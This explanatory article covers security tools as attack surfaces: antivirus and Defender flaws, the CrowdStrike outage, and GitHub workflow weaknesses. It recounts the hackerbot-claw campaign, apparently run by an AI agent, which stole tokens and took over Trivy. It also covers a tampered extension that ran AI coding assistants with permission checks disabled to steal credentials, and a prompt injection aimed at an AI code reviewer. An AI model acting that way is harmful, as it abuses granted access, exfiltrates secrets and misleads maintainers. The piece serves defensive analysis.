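# Automated defensive tools as an attack surface for AI agents

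## What defensive tools do and what they take on trust

Defensive automation is software that inspects, isolates, judges or responds to possible threats without a person deciding each case. Familiar examples are antivirus programs that delete infected files and filters that hold back suspicious emails. A newer example is a language model that sorts overnight security alerts before staff arrive. Organisations depend on these tools because their staff could never read all the files, messages and log entries that pass through their systems. But the tools have to handle material that attackers choose, and they usually need wide access to do this across a whole system.

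That combination makes them worth attacking. A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can send it input or otherwise affect it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes the points from which an attacker could extract data. A new defensive tool closes off some of these points and adds others, such as its own inputs and the channel that delivers its updates. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found severe flaws in Symantec's antivirus products and told network administrators to think of antivirus as "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface" (Fortune, 2016).

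### The main kinds of tool

NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) describes antivirus software as the most common technical control against malware. Antivirus software examines almost everything on a machine, including files as users download, open or run them, attachments as they are sent or received, and the behaviour of programs such as browsers. It mainly looks for features of known malware, which vendors distribute as *signatures*. When it detects malware in a file, it immediately tries to remove the malware, and if it cannot, it quarantines or deletes the file. Endpoint detection and response tools (an endpoint is a laptop, server or similar machine) rely more on behaviour. They record what programs do and can stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network. Both kinds of tool need extensive access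 to the machine. Microsoft Defender Antivirus, for example, runs under Local System, one of the most powerful accounts on a Windows machine, because it has to inspect the whole system, according to Microsoft's documentation.

Mail scanners do similar work on messages entering an organisation. They unpack attachments, block risky file types and check senders and links against lists of known malicious ones, which gives them access to the whole organisation's correspondence. They withhold messages they judge harmful and deliver the rest, which readers may well open with less suspicion because the messages passed the scan.

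Vulnerability scanners compare the software on a machine, or the components inside an application, with lists of known flaws. Some use an administrator's credentials to log in to the machines they examine. They report what needs repair, and in many companies a bad result also stops a software release. Scanners often run inside a *build pipeline* (often called CI/CD), the automated steps that test, check and publish software when its code changes. In an open-source project, the code under test may come from anyone on the internet, and the pipeline often runs that code as well as reading it. The same pipeline may hold the passwords and signing keys for publishing the software, and a passing check may be the only requirement for releasing a change.

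A *sandbox* is an isolated environment meant to keep programs running inside it from affecting anything outside. Souppaya and Scarfone describe how it restricts a program's operations and its access to memory and files, and how it can return to a known good state each time it starts. A malware sandbox deliberately runs a suspicious file in isolation and records what the file does. It should need very little access to the rest of the company, but other tools may rely on its verdict, as when a mail scanner uses it to decide whether to release or block a message.

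Alerts and logs from all these tools go to a security operations centre, the team that watches over an organisation's systems. Triage there means deciding which alerts deserve a person's time, and once an alert is labelled benign, probably nobody looks at it again. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of attacks on this step, describes analysts who spend much of their day reading mixed evidence, connecting weak signals and writing short judgements. Language models suit this work, and Microsoft and Google both sell products that apply one to the incoming data. Some of these assistants only read and summarise, while others can lock accounts or isolate machines.

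### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such a system as at least one generative model and the software that equips it with tools. It adds that organisations can deploy agents with little or no human oversight. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model's output triggers an action, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. Attackers can use agents to probe a company's defences repeatedly, and the company can use them to read and respond to alerts.

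Prompt injection is text written so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction. In the indirect form, which matters most for defensive tools, the attacker plants the text in a document, web page or log entry that the model will read later. NIST attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database distinguishes commands from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to limit what a deceived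 model can do. Training does make models more resistant, but scores on a fixed set of attacks can overstate their resistance. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against a model from October 2024, while the strongest new attack, tailored to that model, succeeded 81% of the time. That model is long out of date, but the gap between the two attacks is still a reason for caution about any single resistance score.

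### Compromise and evasion

An attacker can defeat a defensive tool by evasion or by compromise. *Evasion* means getting past the tool unnoticed while leaving it intact, as when new malware matches none of a scanner's signatures. *Compromise* means making the tool run the attacker's code, leak its secrets or act for the attacker. Evasion leaves the company roughly where it would have been without the tool, but compromise can leave it worse off because the attacker now has the tool's access.

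MITRE, the US non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' behaviour, draws a similar distinction. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the catalogue's version of 28 April 2026 split the Defense Evasion heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE defines Stealth as hiding one's actions so that they look like normal behaviour, and Defense Impairment as breaking security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. Impairment is broader than compromise because it also covers an intruder who already has administrator's rights and turns the firewall off.

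A file that crashes the scanner, so that nothing is scanned, is harder to classify, but "impairment" is the right label. MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) covers the use of flaws in security software to shut it down or weaken it, and lists crashes, unexpected restarts and gaps in monitoring data among the signs to watch for. The attack isn't evasion, because the tool is no longer intact and a crash tends to leave traces. It isn't compromise either, because the scanner has run none of the attacker's code and disclosed no information. The idea dates back to at least 2013, when *How do Viruses Attack Anti-Virus Programs* described archives that tie up the processor or fill the disk when a scanner tries to unpack them.

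The effect of the crash depends on how the mail server was set up to behave while its scanner is down. If the server delivers messages anyway (failing open), the attacker gets the same result as evading the scanner, but for every message that arrives until the scanner is back. If it holds them (failing closed), the attacker has stopped the company's mail. Either way, the crash deserves investigation, because a flaw that crashes a program can sometimes let an attacker take it over.

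Two other common cases are hard to classify as evasion or compromise. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, studied four commercial antivirus products and showed that carelessly designed signatures let an attacker use the scanner against the data it should protect. The scanner needs no foreign code, but it acts for the attacker, so it counts as compromised. The other case is text injected into a language model. This is evasion if the text only gets the attacker's own file labelled harmless and leaves the model's judgment of the next file unchanged. An agent is compromised if the text gets it to use its powers on the attacker's behalf.

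### Five trust assumptions

A *trust assumption* is something a tool or its user takes to be true without checking it each time. Five of them matter for the tools described here, though not every tool relies on all five:

1. Hostile input can be read safely.
2. High privilege will not be misused.
3. The tool and its updates are genuine.
4. The isolation holds.
5. The verdict reflects the evidence and not the attacker's wishes.

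Before a scanner can judge a file, it has to take the file's format apart, and the code that does this (a *parser*) is intricate and easy to get wrong. Ormandy (2016) found flaws in Symantec's products that affected the default configuration and could be exploited without any action from the user. Microsoft acknowledges that researchers inside and outside the company found flaws in Defender's parsers that could have let an attacker run code. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) suggested using different antivirus products on different mail servers, partly because any one product might contain an exploitable flaw.

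*Privilege*, the access and powers that a program holds on a system, determines how much damage such a flaw can do. Symantec's software ran at the highest level available, and on Windows some of the vulnerable code ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Fortune counted 17 affected business products and eight for consumers and small firms. Web browsers also read files from strangers all day, but their designers put most of the parsing into processes with few powers, so an attacker who exploits a bug in such a process still has to break out of it. *SoK* (2026), a study of browser flaws, looked at 170 bug reports about images, fonts, video and other binary input, and 135 of them matched that design.

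Antivirus makers can apply the idea only in part, because a tool that has to change things on a machine must keep some power over it. In 2018 Microsoft made it possible to run Defender's riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted files and expanding archives, in a separate process with low privileges. The privileged part still repaired infected files, since an attacker who took over the low-privilege process might otherwise have used the repair function to alter files.

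Updates pose a different problem because a harmful one comes, or appears to come, from the tool's own maker. Antivirus software works best with current signatures, so Souppaya and Scarfone recommend that administrators test and approve updates centrally and deliver them throughout the organisation. This is sound advice, but a corrupted update that got past those tests could reach every machine. An attack that reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust is a *supply-chain compromise*. Attackers carried out one by compromising releases of the vulnerability scanner Trivy.

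Isolation also has limits. Souppaya and Scarfone explain that when a company runs separate operating systems on one machine, a break-in on one does not affect the other unless it involves the virtualization software that separates them. A sandbox also usually needs deliberate openings to take in files, send out reports, and sometimes reach other services. Services of that kind were central to an incident in July 2026.

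Souppaya and Scarfone warn that no indicator is completely reliable and that antivirus software may label harmless activity as malicious. The fifth assumption allows for mistaken verdicts and holds only that an attacker cannot choose which ones occur. This is especially hard to maintain for logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* points out that attackers deliberately write many of the fields in a security log, since the log records what they typed and sent. A conventional program stores such a field as a string of characters, but a language model may also treat it as an instruction. The string is still evidence, so the analyst cannot remove it without losing part of the record.

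### One attachment on its way to a reader

The assumptions defensive tools make are easiest to see when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new supplier emails an ordinary PDF invoice to a company's accounts department.

The mail scanner receives the invoice first. It has to parse the file to check whether it is harmless, using the same parsers it would use on an attack, and the company assumes that these parsers can read hostile input safely. The scanner then compares the contents with signatures it downloaded that morning. Nobody at the company has examined the individual signatures or the scanner's code, so the company also assumes that the tool and its updates are genuine.

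Because the supplier is new, the scanner also sends a copy of the invoice to a malware sandbox. The sandbox opens it in a virtual machine, watches for a few minutes and records nothing unusual. Opening the file this way assumes that the isolation holds, since nothing else would keep a malicious file away from the company's other systems. The sandbox returns the verdict "benign", and the scanner delivers the message on the assumption that the verdict reflects the evidence, which it does for this invoice. A malicious file might have evaded detection and received the same verdict by recognising the sandbox and doing nothing harmful for those few minutes.

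When the accountant opens the invoice, the antivirus program on the laptop scans it again and may catch something the first scan missed. However, another set of parsers now handles the file, possibly in a process with full control of the laptop, so the company is also trusting that this control will not be misused.

The logs also record the invoice email's sender address, subject line and attachment name. The supplier chose all of that text. A language model in the security operations centre reads it along with thousands of other entries and summarises the delivery as routine. The company is assuming that the model can safely read text written by an outsider, and that its summary reflects what happened rather than what the outsider wants it to report.

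## Antivirus engines and mail scanners

Antivirus engines and mail scanners depend on both of the first two assumptions, that software can read hostile input safely and that nobody will misuse its high privilege. Many other programs depend on only one. A photo viewer opens files from strangers but runs with a single user's privileges, while a backup program may have full control of a machine but can copy files without interpreting them. A scanner often reads hostile files while running with high privilege, so one mistake in its parsing code can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

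### How file handling adds attack surface

Attackers can disguise a file by renaming it, so scanners usually work out the format from the contents and choose a parser to match. As a result, an outsider can reach almost any parser in the product, including those for formats the recipient never uses. An accounts department may receive only PDFs and spreadsheets, but its mail scanner may still contain parsers for dozens of old archive formats. An attacker who knows of a bug in one of those parsers can exploit it by emailing a file in that format. The scanner's maker can't easily drop the old formats, because attackers could then use them to hide malware.

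A scanner also has to unpack an archive to check the files inside, some of which may be archives too. The archive records the size of its contents, so the attacker controls the numbers that the unpacking code uses to reserve memory. If the code relies on a false number, it may write past the space it reserved. This is a buffer overflow, a common form of memory corruption, and it can lead to *remote code execution*, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Malware authors also often compress or scramble their programs. To see what such a program does, many engines run it briefly in an emulator, a simulated computer inside the scanner. The emulator adds to the intricate code that handles hostile input.

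Repairing and deleting files causes a different problem. A scanner that removes malware has to change files that ordinary users cannot touch, and it does so while other programs are running. After the scanner checks a file, but before it deletes or restores it, another program may change which file the name refers to. The scanner then acts on the wrong file with its own high privileges. Programmers call this a race condition. In a related class of flaw, called link following, a program follows a link to a file without properly checking where the link leads.

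Memory corruption in a parser can let an outsider break into a system, possibly just by sending a file. A race condition in the repair code usually helps only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, perhaps after stealing an employee's password. The flaw lets them go from an ordinary account to full control of it.

### Flaws that let outsiders in

In December 2015, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported that a file could take over FireEye's network appliances when the appliances analysed it. Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich found the flaw. The appliances inspected traffic entering and leaving a company, so an attacker could take one over by emailing the file to someone there, even if the recipient never opened it. FireEye released a fix within days.

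The following year, Ormandy reported flaws in Symantec's products that the maintainers of open-source libraries had already publicly fixed. Symantec had taken some of its unpacking code from those libraries and, according to Ormandy, had not updated it for at least seven years.

In May 2017 Ormandy and Silvanovich found a flaw in the Microsoft Malware Protection Engine, Defender's scanning engine. Its interpreter for examining suspicious scripts could treat one type of data as another. An attacker who got the engine to scan a file could use this error to run code with SYSTEM privileges. Microsoft released a fix within days. Symantec and Microsoft both said, when they announced their fixes, that they knew of no attacks using the flaws.

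Attackers exploited a flaw in Barracuda's Email Security Gateway, an appliance that filters a company's mail before delivery. The appliance mishandled the names of files inside some attached archives, so attackers could put commands in those names and the appliance would run them, an attack known as command injection. Barracuda discovered and disclosed the attacks in May 2023 and quickly released a patch, but the attackers had been using the flaw since at least October 2022. Barracuda reported signs of compromise on about 5% of its active appliances. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Barracuda, attributed the attacks to a group spying for China and found victims in at least 16 countries, almost a third of them government agencies.

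In June 2023 Barracuda told affected customers to replace their appliances, even if they had patched them. Patching fixed the original flaw but did not remove the software that intruders had installed to keep their access. The FBI repeated the advice in August. In December Barracuda patched the gateway again, after attackers exploited a flaw in an open-source library that the gateway used to read Excel files.

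Flaws that could give an attacker initial access still turn up. On 19 May 2026 Microsoft fixed a buffer overflow in Defender's engine that allowed remote code execution. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45584* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.1 out of 10. It was harder to exploit than the 2017 flaw. According to K7 Labs' *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker would have to persuade someone at the machine to take several actions before Defender scanned the malicious file in the necessary way. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 20 May, according to the record in the public database GCVE (2026), but that was only a day after the fix.

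### The Microsoft Defender flaws of 2026

The Defender flaws that attracted most attention in 2026 require a foothold. In April a researcher using the names Chaotic Eclipse and Nightmare Eclipse began publishing working attack code for Defender *zero-days*, flaws that become known or are first used before a fix exists. The researcher is a former Microsoft employee, according to TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026). The security firm Huntress attributes the releases to frustration with Microsoft's handling of flaw reports. BornCity's *Windows Defender 0-days* (2026), a blog post critical of Microsoft, gives a similar account, in which the company had responded negatively to a private report.

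BlueHammer, the first of the flaws, lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain SYSTEM privileges. Microsoft (2026) classes it as insufficiently fine-grained access control in Defender, while Huntress describes a race condition that can expose protected password data. RedSun also leads to SYSTEM privileges. Field Effect's *Three Microsoft Defender Zero-days Reported Exploited* (2026) reports that it makes Defender overwrite protected system files. Microsoft's RedSun advisory (2026) lists link following as the cause, and its RoguePlanet advisory (2026) lists the same class of flaw, again leading to SYSTEM privileges. In all three cases the attacker exploits Defender's own privileges, so these are compromises of the tool.

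UnDefend blocks updates to Defender's malware definitions, so Defender gradually becomes worse at recognising new malware. In MITRE's terms this is impairment, and it gives the attacker no extra privileges. Cyber Daily matches UnDefend to a denial-of-service flaw with a severity of only 4 out of 10, although the flaw could stop Defender's antimalware platform entirely. Huntress found that UnDefend works only while the attacker's program is running, and that Defender recovers once the program stops. The low score seems fair for UnDefend alone, but an intruder can combine it with a flaw that does give extra privileges.

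Huntress investigated an intrusion in which someone tried to use BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend, apparently without success. The intruder had probably entered with stolen credentials for the victim company's remote-access system. Huntress saw a BlueHammer program on 10 April, which Defender blocked and quarantined, and RedSun and UnDefend on 16 April. The intruder tried to use options that UnDefend does not have, and Huntress's staff easily shut it down. Field Effect gives the same dates for the first exploitation and also mentions stolen remote-access credentials, so it may be describing the same intrusion.

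Huntress concluded from the commands that a person was working at a keyboard. One of the commands came from a Microsoft 365 Copilot process, and Huntress could not find out why. This is only weak evidence that an AI agent took part.

CISA provided evidence that attackers used BlueHammer more widely. It added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 22 April and later linked it to ransomware attacks, as TechSpot reported. Microsoft's advisory, last revised on 30 April, still marks BlueHammer as not exploited. Microsoft generally makes this assessment when it first publishes an advisory, so the entry may be out of date. For the same reason, the "not exploited" entry for RoguePlanet offers limited reassurance. Microsoft does report detecting exploitation of RedSun.

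| Flaw | What it allows | Became public in 2026 | Known use by attackers | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer (CVE-2026-33825) | SYSTEM privileges from an ordinary account | 2 April according to Huntress, 3 April according to BornCity | Huntress saw it on 10 April | 14 April |
| RedSun (CVE-2026-41091) | SYSTEM privileges from an ordinary account | April | Huntress saw it on 16 April | 19 May |
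| UnDefend (CVE-2026-45498) | Blocking of Defender's updates | April | Huntress saw it on 16 April | May |
| RoguePlanet (CVE-2026-50656) | SYSTEM privileges from an ordinary account | 9 June | Microsoft records none | 8 July |

Microsoft's advisories list fixed versions for BlueHammer, RedSun and RoguePlanet, and Cyber Daily reports a patch for UnDefend. Defender normally installs these fixes automatically, but Microsoft advises customers to check that updates are arriving. A machine that stopped updating in April would still be at risk. Cyber Daily lists the Defender platform version that fixed BlueHammer as the last one vulnerable to UnDefend.

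SecurityWeek (2026) reported that the researcher published RoguePlanet on 9 June and then, on Microsoft's regular patch day in August, released ShieldBreak, a way around the fix for it. Microsoft confirmed that ShieldBreak was a new flaw in the engine that raised an attacker's privileges, according to Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft’s patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026). Microsoft released a fix on 3 September. Within days the researcher published ShieldCrash, which reportedly gets around that fix too (SecurityWeek, *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*, 2026). As of 10 September, Microsoft had not publicly confirmed this second bypass, according to SOCRadar's *ShieldCrash PoC* (2026).

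Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at the security company SOCRadar, told SecurityWeek that the repeated bypasses suggest a need for broader redesign. That seems reasonable, since each fix apparently closed one route but left open others that led to the same result. Sandboxing the scanner might not be enough, because repairs would still need high privilege.

BigDiskBuster, also released in September, blocks Defender's updates by using up disk space. The Hacker News' *Researcher Drops BigDiskBuster Zero-Day PoC That Blocks Microsoft Defender Updates* (2026) found no patch or advisory for it at the time. Microsoft also fixes flaws in Defender through automatic updates, so an attacker who blocks them might keep older flaws open as well as leaving the malware definitions out of date.

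The problem extends beyond Microsoft. In late August the same researcher published a flaw in a Kaspersky endpoint product, which Kaspersky patched on 31 August, according to Expert Insights' *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Three Zero-Days In A Week, Two In Security Software* (2026). Flaws in Avast's software and CrowdStrike's Falcon followed in early September. Both let an attacker gain SYSTEM privileges, according to SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*. One researcher's choice of targets is not enough to judge which company writes the safest software.

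### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A privileged defensive tool can also cause great damage without being attacked. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows machines running Falcon, its endpoint detection and response software. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, where an error can stop the whole computer. The update caused this part to read outside the memory set aside for its data, and the machines crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check before release missed the fault because the checking program had a bug.

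CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Many of the computers could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them one by one. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon software but not configuration updates of this kind, so even a company that tested new versions first would have received the faulty file.

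The outage shows how far and how quickly a single update to a privileged tool can spread, although it gave nobody access to the machines and should not count as an attack. An attacker who controlled the same channel could do at least as much harm, but would first have to get past the maker's own security. The damage also depends on where the failing code runs. A bad update described in Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender is crashing on some PCs, but there is a fix* crashed Defender and broke its scans, which is a much smaller problem than a computer that cannot start.

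### Are these flaws rare enough to ignore?

Much of the evidence suggests that attacks through security software are rare compared with the attacks that the same software stops every day. BlueHammer, RedSun and RoguePlanet are useful only to an attacker who has already got in, and antivirus software and mail filters prevent many first entries. Defender quarantined the BlueHammer program that Huntress saw on 10 April, four days before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Intruders who want more privileges also have options other than Defender. SecurityWeek counted a record 974 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's September 2026 patches, and Defender accounts for only a few of the flaws that Microsoft fixes.

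Turning the software off would therefore be a poor response for most companies. According to Microsoft's advisories, attackers cannot exploit the three flaws on machines where Defender is disabled. But a company that disabled it without a replacement would give up everyday protection to avoid a much less common attack.

The objection is weaker for flaws that give attackers initial access. A mail gateway receives messages from anyone, and all customers running the same version share the same flaw, so an attacker who finds one can choose among thousands of organisations. The Barracuda attackers did this for about seven months before the company noticed. A small shop using the gateway might reasonably worry more about ordinary ransomware, but a government ministry had good reason to worry about the gateway itself. Past rarity may also be a poor guide to future risk if AI makes such flaws easier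 to find.

Nobody appears to have published the figures needed to settle the comparison. Makers of security software often report how many malicious files or messages they have blocked, but many of those, such as copies of an old virus, would have failed anyway. The comparison also requires a count of intrusions that succeeded because of a flaw in a security product, and the public record consists mostly of advisories and a few detailed investigations. CISA's catalogue links BlueHammer to ransomware but doesn't give the number of victims or show whether the attackers could have succeeded without it.

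The known cases are probably also an undercount. An intruder with SYSTEM privileges can often delete logs or switch off the tools that would have recorded the attack, so investigators may find the ransomware without learning how the intruder gained control. Barracuda's figure of 5% is unusually informative because the company could look for signs of compromise across its appliances. No similar figure exists for the Defender flaws, although Defender runs on far more machines.

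## Automated checks on contributed code

Checks on contributed code often have to run that code, whereas antivirus engines mostly just read hostile files. Maintainers can't easily tell whether a change works without building and testing the software, so in an open-source project, a stranger can make the build pipeline run code just by proposing a change.

### How a check becomes dangerous

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a contributor makes a copy of a project (a fork), edits it, and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edits. The request starts the project's workflows, which are files of instructions for the build pipeline. A workflow may run tests, correct formatting or add a label to the request.

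GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains two ways to start a workflow from a pull request. With the ordinary trigger, the workflow runs the contributor's code but has only a read-only access token and none of the project's other secrets. The privileged trigger, pull_request_target, gives the workflow access to the project's secrets and often a token that can change the project, but by default the workflow runs only the project's own code. Maintainers use it for jobs such as labelling, which need write permission but don't need to run the contributor's code.

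Either arrangement is fairly safe until a maintainer combines the dangerous parts of both in a workflow that has the privileged trigger and also fetches and runs the submitted code, perhaps because the tests need a password for a private server. The stranger's code then runs with the project's credentials. Malicious code can be in a build script, a settings file or a dependency, so a workflow may run it even if no step obviously does so. GitHub Security Lab warned that this combination could let attackers steal secrets or take over the repository, which holds a project's code and history. Socket, a software security company, dates the warning to 2021.

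Two other mistakes have similar results. Some workflows paste text that a stranger chose, such as a file name, into a command. This is command injection, the kind of flaw that attackers used against Barracuda's mail gateway. Other workflows start when someone posts a particular comment, without checking whether that person belongs to the project.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began exploiting these mistakes in well-known projects. Its owner had created it on 20 February, and its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the monitoring company Datadog, examines the account's activity log. Between 27 February and 2 March the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues (public reports of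 problems) in nine repositories.

The earliest detailed account, *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), came from StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build pipelines. It lists seven targets, two of which are security scanners. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), published by the AI security company Pillar Security, covers six of the seven.

| Target | Weakness | Sharma's finding | Cohen's finding |
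|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | Workflow ran submitted code while holding a powerful token | Repository taken over | Code ran |
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | Quality check ran submitted code while holding a token | Code ran, token stolen | Code ran, token stolen |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Anyone could start a workflow that ran a submitted script | Code ran | Code ran |
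| Datadog's scanner for infrastructure settings | Workflow pasted file names into a command | Code probably ran | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Workflow pasted a branch name into a command | Code probably ran | Unconfirmed |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | Workflow pasted a branch name into a command | Code partly ran | Not covered |
| Ambient Code's platform | AI reviewer loaded submitted instructions | Model refused | Model refused |

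Sharma's text gives three different totals for the successful attacks: "at least 4" near the top, at least six further down, and five in the closing summary. StepSecurity updated the text as more facts emerged, which may explain some of the difference, but the total also depends on what counts as success. At RustPython, the pipeline began to carry out the command hidden in the branch name, but an encoding error stopped it from fetching the attacker's program. At Microsoft, the main evidence of success is a pause of more than two and a half minutes in a step that should take milliseconds.

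Cohen confirms code execution in only three repositories: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog later confirmed that the attacker's command had also run in its pipeline, which makes four confirmed cases. The attacker's code probably ran in Microsoft's repository too.

The theft from awesome-go could have been serious, since more than 140,000 GitHub users have bookmarked the list. The attacker made six attempts over 18 hours, according to Sharma. One attempt ran code successfully, and the next, 11 minutes later, sent the project's token to the attacker's server. The token let its holder change files and merge pull requests. It would have expired after about an hour, and Cohen could not determine whether anyone used it in that time.

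### The takeover of Trivy

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, which thousands of organisations run in their build pipelines. Trivy's vulnerable workflow dated from October 2025. A comment in the file stated that the workflow never executed code from pull requests, but it loaded one of its own components from the copy submitted in the pull request, so an attacker could replace that component. The workflow also held a token with broad access to Aqua's other repositories. *MegaGame10418*, from the security company BoostSecurity, reports that BoostSecurity's automated scanner identified the weakness on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack.

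Sharma writes that hackerbot-claw stole the token through a pull request early on 28 February and used it 19 minutes later to deface the project's front page. Cohen says the entire takeover lasted less than 45 minutes. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, on Stephane Robert's blog, reproduces a longer sequence from the maintainers' audit logs.

Shortly after midnight UTC on 27 February, a throwaway account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request on Trivy and closed it about a minute later. BoostSecurity recovered the program the request ran and concluded that it had probably sent the token out within ten minutes. Someone was using the token by noon, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its own pull request. Based on the logs, a Trivy maintainer believes the same attacker was probably behind both accounts.

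The worst damage came on 1 March, when a script deleted almost all of Trivy's published releases, 97 by Cohen's count, and the attacker then renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. Build pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub could no longer scan with it. This blocked all releases from pipelines set to fail closed and allowed those set to fail open to release unchecked software.

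Aqua restored the repository that evening and published a clean version. The maintainers found no changes to the source code, but outsiders can no longer verify the deleted releases.

It is still unclear which credential the attacker used for the deletions. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) infers that Aqua replaced the stolen token around 06:00 UTC on 28 February, because automated jobs that relied on it began failing that day. If so, the attacker must have had another way in 18 hours later. Aqua Security acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it did not replace every exposed credential, which left the attacker with access that led to malicious Trivy releases later in March.

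On 27 and 28 February, the attacker also published two tampered versions of Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code on Open VSX, a public extension marketplace. They stayed there for about 34 hours in all. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), a record in a public database of malicious packages, identifies the extension as a compromised copy of the official one, and NIST lists its severity as 10 out of 10.

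The extension tried to start five AI coding assistants on the developer's machine with their permission checks turned off. It gave them written instructions to collect credentials and send them out, instead of searching for passwords itself. Cohen found no confirmed victims and could not explain why, since the extension was publicly available and many developers use Trivy.

### How autonomous was the attacker?

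The claim that an AI agent ran the campaign rests partly on the account's profile, where its owner could have written anything. Cohen looked for independent evidence in the account's public records. The account changed one copy of a project only 11 seconds after making it, sent some test requests about a minute apart, and labelled its work with structured session numbers. This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of a language model, because an ordinary script can work as fast, and the attacker may have prepared the changes in advance.

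Other records suggest that a person was involved. Someone started ten of the profile's 69 automated updates by hand, in four sessions. About half an hour after the token theft that Cohen attributes to the bot, the account cut its public updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, apparently to attract less notice. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and the strategy while a language model wrote the attack code and opened the pull requests. Sharma accepts the profile more readily and writes, "This wasn't a human attacker working weekends." BoostSecurity identifies the agent as OpenClaw but doesn't explain how it knows.

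Cohen's reading fits the evidence best. It leaves open how much the model contributed to the most damaging attack, because the token that gave access to Trivy probably went to the throwaway account. BoostSecurity found that this account had tried a similar attack on a test repository in January, and it describes the program used against Trivy as effective but "not innovative". Its findings include no evidence that an AI was behind the account.

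### The attempt to mislead an AI reviewer

One attack in the campaign could only have targeted a language model. Ambient Code's project used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review pull requests. Claude Code reads a file of project instructions before it starts work, and the workflow loaded the pull request's version of this file. The attacker replaced its contents with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change to the repository and post a false approval.

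The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the prompt injection and posted a public warning instead of an approval. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again with instructions disguised as ordinary project policy, and the model rejected those too. Its second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents, according to Sharma.

Restrictions on the reviewer's tools would have prevented most of the damage even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions. The workflow allowed the model to read pull requests, list issues and post comments, but not to write files or save changes to the repository. The model could still have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a busy maintainer to merge the request, so the project depended on the model's judgment to prevent that part of the attack.

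The project's settings also made the attack easier, because any GitHub user could start the review and the workflow had permission to change the repository. Anthropic's documentation warns against opening the review to everyone, and its examples give the reviewer read-only access. Cohen recommends loading the instruction file from the project's own branch, which would have prevented the reviewer from using the attacker's version as its instructions.

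Two refusals are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a more persistent attacker. Hamsen and colleagues cite tests in which an attacker allowed 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the same period, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5.

### How Datadog contained the attack

Datadog receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week and uses BewAIre, a system built on language models, to look for malicious ones. On 27 February, BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened a pull request on the company's infrastructure scanner. The workflow had tried to run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alert. That attempt failed, but the attacker opened another request 18 minutes later, and the command ran within 15 seconds.

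Detection therefore showed Datadog's staff where to look but could not have prevented the attack, because the vulnerable workflow ran before anyone could respond. The company's existing restrictions did more to limit the harm. The attacker used the workflow's token, which had write access to the repository, to add a new branch containing a harmless change. But Datadog's rules for all its repositories prevented anyone from changing the main branch without a pull request, restricted changes to release tags, and stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues found that no critical secrets had been at risk.

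Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first request. Sharma gives 9 hours and Cohen more than 12, but Datadog's own timeline is probably the most reliable.

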